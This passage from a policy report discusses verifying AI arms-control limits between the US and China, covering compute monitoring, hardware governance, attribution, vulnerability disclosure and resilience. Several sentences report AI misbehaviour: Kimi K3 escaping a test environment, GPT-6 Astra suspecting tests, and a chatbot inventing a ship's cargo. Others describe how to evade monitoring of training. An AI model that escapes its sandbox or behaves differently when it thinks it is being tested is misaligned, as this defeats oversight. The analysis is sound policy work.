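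ExTRUST's weak point is that states choose what to enter. A state could leave out its most valuable flaws, or enter a guess to find out whether a rival has a particular flaw or to trick the rival into disclosing it. Even if states are honest, two different flaws will match if the standard description is too general, and a state may disclose one that nobody else had. ExTRUST could therefore help willing states shrink their stockpiles, but it could not show that a stockpile was small.

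AI might make the system more useful by increasing the overlap between states' stockpiles. Suppose popular software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws and two states each find some at random. If each finds 500, they share about 25, or 5 per cent of each stockpile. If better models let each find 2,000, they share about 400, or 20 per cent.

### Finding the data centres

An agreement could instead limit how much computing anyone uses to train a model. Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and produce a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking such a limit into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and controlling what known chips do.

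New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small numbers. The table shows what an outsider might notice at sites of different sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100.

| Chips | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
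| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test with satellite images, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Paper records help to identify what satellite images miss. Researchers have used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state had deliberately hidden. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, because these estimates rely on public methods.

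A hidden site with 10,000 chips could train an advanced AI model in less than a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, then in three years 1,250 chips could train the same model in the same time, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

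backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. The best hacking models may therefore still need a conspicuous site. But several proposed limits look too high. Of the four proposals with specific thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban only training above 10²⁷ operations, more than ten times what most of this year's Claude models used. Both would require a licence from 10²⁵.

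### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check a company's account of its training by repeating part of the training. The company saves copies of its model at intervals, and an inspector picks two consecutive copies and redoes the training between them. If the result does not match the second copy, the company's account is false. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that this method still needs research. The method also cannot reveal a training run that the company never declared.

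*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that, to catch undeclared work, AI companies log everything their chips do and publish how much goes to developing better models. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that determined cheating would defeat the basic version, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, an error of that size would still equal 60,000 chips' worth of work.

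Chips could also do some of the checking. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie describe a second processor that would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could record how much computing the chip did, or stop the chip if nobody renewed its licence. Since neither China nor the United States would trust the other's design, they suggest that each side supply its own processor and that the chip lock if the two processors give conflicting results.

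Inspectors would closely examine perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 10,000, enough for a serious training site, the chance would be over 99.99 per cent. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it, so the scheme would be much better at preventing secret training than at preventing theft.

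None of this is ready, and Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, then another four years to get them into widespread use. By then, China may make more of its own advanced chips, and it may be harder to install the controls through the few companies that now dominate production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds checks that do not depend on the chip and could start sooner, including taps on a data centre's network cables and programmes for whistleblowers.

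Even a perfect record of large training runs would miss some dangerous models. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it, so a state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapts it for hacking can skip most of the training. A developer can also train a large model in secret and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, with no large site to find.

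Limits on the models themselves might catch more of these cases, but models are hard to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage, in which models learn to write code, among other things. A company could make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

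### Running a model in secret

Limits on running models would be harder to check than limits on training, because an attack needs few chips. A model with a trillion parameters fits on about 13 data-centre chips, so a container with 100 chips could hold seven copies. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or more, which would miss a single copy.

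Companies that rent out models or chips can see more of what their customers do. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring how customers used Claude. Cloud providers already keep billing records, and governments could require them to identify their customers. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not tested it properly against people who disguise their work. None of these measures would work on an intelligence agency that runs its own copy of a model in its own building.

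A promise to keep humans in control of AI agents, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly made in November, raises the same difficulty. A government could show inspectors an agent that must ask an officer for permission before each step, then turn that requirement off after they leave.

### Attribution as verification

A rule against attacking hospitals can be checked without inspecting anyone's computers. If a hospital's systems fail, doctors and patients notice, and investigators can examine the damage, though they must still work out who was responsible. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports that researcher Helene Pleil and her colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and suggested regulating how states use cyber tools instead of the tools themselves.

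A commentary for China-US Focus acknowledges that critics scoff at such rules and ask what would stop states from cheating. Attribution can at most make cheating riskier, and it is slow. The American and British governments took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya attack. States can also hire criminals or plant false clues. Intruders who have not yet damaged anything may go unnoticed for years, so a ban on pre-positioning would be much harder to check than a ban on attacks.

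An agreement could also make each state responsible for any AI agent it runs, even when the agent carries out an attack that no government ordered. Investigators would then have to trace the agent but would not have to prove intent.

Other governments also have to believe the finding, and they have reason to doubt an accusation from a rival. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate state cyberattacks, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of experts that would exclude governments. Excluding governments would make the consortium's findings more credible but could deprive it of evidence. The NSA learned about Chinese hackers by breaking into their computers, and would be reluctant to show outsiders how.

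An international body can publicly assign blame for an attack over a great power's objections, as happened with chemical weapons in Syria. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the international team that was assigning blame for the attacks. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation assign blame itself. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. That finding took three years, however, and digital evidence is easier to fake than traces of sarin.

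### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this point, with their editing.) They also argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They think China wants limits because it is behind and would benefit if everyone slowed down. Instead of an agreement, they want the United States to advance as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

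History gives some support to doubts about verification. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI cyber weapons than missiles are, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

But their alternative depends on much of the same monitoring. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg give examples of failure. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with fraud over AI servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg believe stricter enforcement could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years. It would also make an agreement on chips easier to verify.

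Whether limits would favour China depends on their design. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep its lead. If both accepted a fixed ceiling that only American models had reached, China could catch up.

Other writers dispute the claim that verification is impossible. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could check limits on developing advanced models. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, examine checks based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, but acknowledge that some are much less mature than others.

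These replies are convincing for large AI companies, which have visible data centres and thousands of employees who might report a violation. They do little to answer Dodge and Hochberg's point about a spy agency running a downloaded model on its own servers.

Cheating also does not make an agreement worthless if the other side finds out in time. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. AI models are improving so quickly that a similar five-year delay would be far too long.

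Good verification would not guarantee an agreement. New START had a well-tested inspection system, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up.

### What could be checked today

| Target | What outsiders could check | Main evasion | Readiness |
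|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled flaws | Which flaws states have in common, if they enter them honestly | Leaving out the best flaws | Research design with no known use between states |
| Training of models | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more, and the chips' declared work | Hidden or scattered chips, efficient training, downloaded models | Satellites and site inspections available now; chip-based controls perhaps 5 to 8 years away |
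| Running of models | Customers of AI and cloud companies | A private copy on a few chips | Partly in use at companies; nothing that would work against a state |
| Conduct, such as attacks on hospitals | The damage and, often, who caused it | Hired criminals, false clues, denial | National and private investigators at work now; no international attribution body |

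## What could lower the risk without verified limits?

Without inspecting a rival, a state can keep people in charge of its own AI agents, report software flaws instead of hoarding them, and prepare its hospitals to recover from an attack. Some of these measures protect the state that takes them even if no other state follows. Other measures, such as not attacking power grids, depend on the rival doing the same. Preparing to recover is probably the most dependable measure, because it helps no matter what caused the failure.

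| Measure | Danger it reduces | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authority over serious cyberattacks | Attacks nobody ordered | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slower operations |
| Targets placed off limits | Nuclear escalation, harm to civilians | Rival governments | Less leverage in a war |
| Military hotline for AI incidents | Accidents mistaken for attacks | American and Chinese armed forces | Exposure of secret operations |
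| Reporting flaws | Leaked or rediscovered exploits | Intelligence agencies | Lost access to foreign systems |
| Review and testing before use | Agents that attack the wrong target | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Delay |
| Protecting model weights | Theft of a capable model | AI companies | Slower research |
| Staged access | Attackers getting a model before defenders are ready | AI companies | Lost sales, excluded defenders |
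| Removing hacking data from training | Dangerous models that anyone can download | Companies that publish weights | Less help for defenders |
| Backups, manual operation, separated networks | Long outages from any cause | Companies and public services | Spare equipment and staff |

### Proposals from a US-Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson, of the American think tank Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

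Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Baptista and Chen (2026) explain in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control.

The rule would still let a person order such an attack. It would also need to cover an agent that strays from an approved target into a nuclear network, so the agent would need new approval before entering each new network. Waiting for approvals would be bearable in a planned attack. If an agent that needs 15 hours waited 15 minutes for each of 20 approvals, it would take 20 hours. But an agent inside a network with no outside connection would be unable to request approval.

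Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

A red line against hacking nuclear systems has a better chance than one protecting civilian infrastructure, since a state that blinds a rival's warning system may provoke the launch it fears. Each government could immediately order its own hackers to stay out of nuclear systems. But the hackers would need to know which networks to avoid, and a rival that supplied a list would be revealing potential targets. Protecting civilian infrastructure would require states to give up more. If the United States is right that China's Volt Typhoon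 hackers broke into American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a conflict, China would lose leverage it spent years acquiring.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The dialogue's American and Chinese teams have already written separate glossaries so that each can see what the other means, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. A shared definition is harder, and Jiang acknowledges in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that it needs more research on how armed forces actually use AI. For hacking, the definition would have to specify at least which steps a person approves and whether that person can stop the agent afterwards.

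Human control also has limits. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had invented its cargo. People were in charge throughout, and a person caught the mistake, but only by going back over the report. An officer who sees only the agent's summary has little chance of catching such a mistake. A useful definition of human control would therefore require some evidence that does not come from the agent.

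The last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, in addition to the official channel that Trump and Xi approved. A government could use it to tell a rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, wrote that Chinese officials need approval from the top, which "may take days if not longer". Xiao would start at a lower level, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

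A government could also launch an attack on purpose, then use a hotline to claim it was an accident and delay retaliation. The recipient would have more reason to believe a caller who explained how to find and shut down the AI agent, because a government that wanted the attack to succeed would not reveal this.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen reported on them. To get around the difficulty of negotiating, a July commentary from Brookings suggests that each country take the precautions it thinks sensible for its own reasons and tell the other what it has learned. Neither step would depend on the other country doing the same. This approach would suit testing and human control, which benefit the country that adopts them. It would help less with putting targets off limits, because the country that does so first gives something up.

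### Reporting flaws instead of keeping them

The US government decides whether to report a flaw or keep it secret through a formal process called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying. If members cannot agree, they vote. Each year, they reconsider every flaw they have kept secret.

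Critics object that the NSA runs the board's secretariat though it has much to lose from disclosure. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed moving the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security. They also wanted to stop agencies from buying flaws under contracts that forbid disclosure, but the 2017 rules still allow this. The FBI had already bypassed the board through such a purchase when it paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, saying it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

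Outsiders can barely judge the results. The government's first public figures, released in 2025, showed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not publish how many it still held.

Other critics think the process discloses too much. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for the American and British signals intelligence agencies, argued in 2016 that it damages intelligence work for little gain in security. A newer problem is China's reporting law. If the NSA reports a flaw to a company that sells the affected product in China, the company may have to tell the Chinese industry ministry within two days, probably before a patch exists. The NSA could reduce this danger by helping to write the patch first.

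AI strengthens the case for disclosure but makes the current process too slow. A board can debate a few dozen flaws a year, while Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 to open-source maintainers by November. Annual reviews also make sense only if others seldom find the same flaw. RAND's old estimate put the chance of rediscovery at 5.7 per cent a year. If AI raises it to 50 per cent, the board would have to meet monthly to keep the risk between reviews that low. A simpler rule would be to disclose flaws in widely used software unless an agency can justify a short delay.

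Volunteers are already struggling with the vulnerability reports they have, so more reports alone would not make anyone safer. An agency that discloses more of the vulnerabilities it knows about would also need to send patches, or money for the people who check them.

### Review and testing before use

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that join it to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal to use. China and Russia have joined. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy, and in 2011 the US Air Force extended its legal reviews to cyber capabilities. No state has to publish the results of its reviews, and a government could classify a hacking agent as a spying tool and skip the review.

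Lawyers can review whether a tool could comply with the law, but only testing can show whether it does. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, but it excludes cyber capabilities. This exclusion matters because an agent that performs well in a familiar network may fail in an unfamiliar one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan and Badman, 2025) warns of poor reliability in unfamiliar environments, though it discusses battlefield weapons.

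Testing need not cost much. Testers need about 3,000 runs without an attack on an outsider to be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes one in fewer than one run in 1,000. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $500,000. Making the tests realistic is harder, because testers may learn little from even 3,000 clean runs if the agent suspects a test, as GPT-6 Astra often did.

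Armed forces must also be willing to wait for the results. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. A commander gains little from a faster agent that attacks the wrong country, so these safeguards may be worth having even if they slow down only American agents.

### Guarding and staging the best models

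In a 2024 study of model theft, RAND set out five levels of security for weights and expected companies to need government help to reach the highest. Simpler steps include keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in 2025. A thief restricted to one megabit per second would need three months to copy a trillion-parameter model, which gives security staff time to notice. These steps also make the weights harder for the company's own researchers to work with.

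A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable 5. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, Anthropic's filters may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks, since the answers it learned from would have contained little about hacking.

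Staged access means offering a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The company gives up sales, and other defenders have to wait. Brookings counted 150 participating organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The refusal is understandable, but a head start for American defenders can look to Beijing like a head start for the NSA, which was using the same model.

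The head start is also short. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A factory that installs patches every three months can do so only once or twice in that time. Staged access therefore most helps organisations that can act quickly, and maintainers of shared software, whose patches protect everyone who uses it.

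### What Moonshot removed

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it tried to make the model worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming work.

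Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. Each model had three attempts per task to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, into a working exploit. Constantin (2026) reports the scores, which all come from Moonshot, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
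|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A model that programs well can evidently work out much of hacking without being taught it. AISI's later tests support this, since the released model matched Mythos 5 on three practice networks and refused none of the tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost of each successful run at about $42. The model did fail on Zero Energy, the network that the Astra models broke into, but nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without the removal.

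Moonshot's restraint shows that a company will accept a limit that no inspector enforces, at least when it gives up little by doing so. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. It is less clear that the limit made anyone safer, because someone who wants a hacking model can download DeepSeek's, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test, or retrain Kimi on the missing material.

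The limit also depends on what other companies have released. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Each time American companies release a better model, the same principle lets Moonshot publish a more dangerous one. Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

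Moonshot also faced some pressure when it made the decision. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. A week before the release, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. Moonshot may have acted partly to satisfy one or both governments. If so, voluntary limits could go further where companies expect a law to follow.

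Moonshot also makes a reasonable case against removing more. Open models help people inspect old software that nobody else checks, and a model must be able to find flaws to help fix them. The comparison may be the most useful thing for other companies to copy, because publishing scores with and without the removal shows how much a promise achieved.

### Recovering from whatever happens

In December 2015, Ukrainian electricity workers restored power within about six hours of a cyberattack by driving to substations and switching the equipment on by hand. They could do this without identifying the attacker or removing the malware first. The ability to restore power by hand would also have helped after a storm, a faulty update or an attack that an AI agent launched without orders.

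Backups can restore data after an attack, much as those workers restored the grid. In March 2019 ransomware spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay, ran some plants by hand and rebuilt its systems from backups, but still lost around $70 million. Backups help only if intruders cannot reach them, and an AI agent that spends 15 hours inside a network has time to look for them. Maersk's surviving copy was offline by luck when NotPetya struck, but companies can deliberately keep a copy offline and test it by restoring data from it.

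Separating a company's office network from the network that controls its machinery keeps an intruder in the first from reaching the second, but the machinery also has to be able to run when the office network is down. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and much of the American east coast was short of fuel for days.

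These preparations also make escalation less likely. A government whose hospitals and airports are still working can wait for investigators before it decides whom to blame. But resilience does nothing about stolen secrets, so countries also have to make changes such as switching to post-quantum cryptography.

The main obstacle is that a water company pays the whole cost of training staff to open valves by hand, while the town gets most of the benefit. Left alone, the company will probably spend too little, and the skill will disappear as older workers retire. Governments can require regular drills in which staff run the plant with the computers switched off, and help small utilities pay for them.
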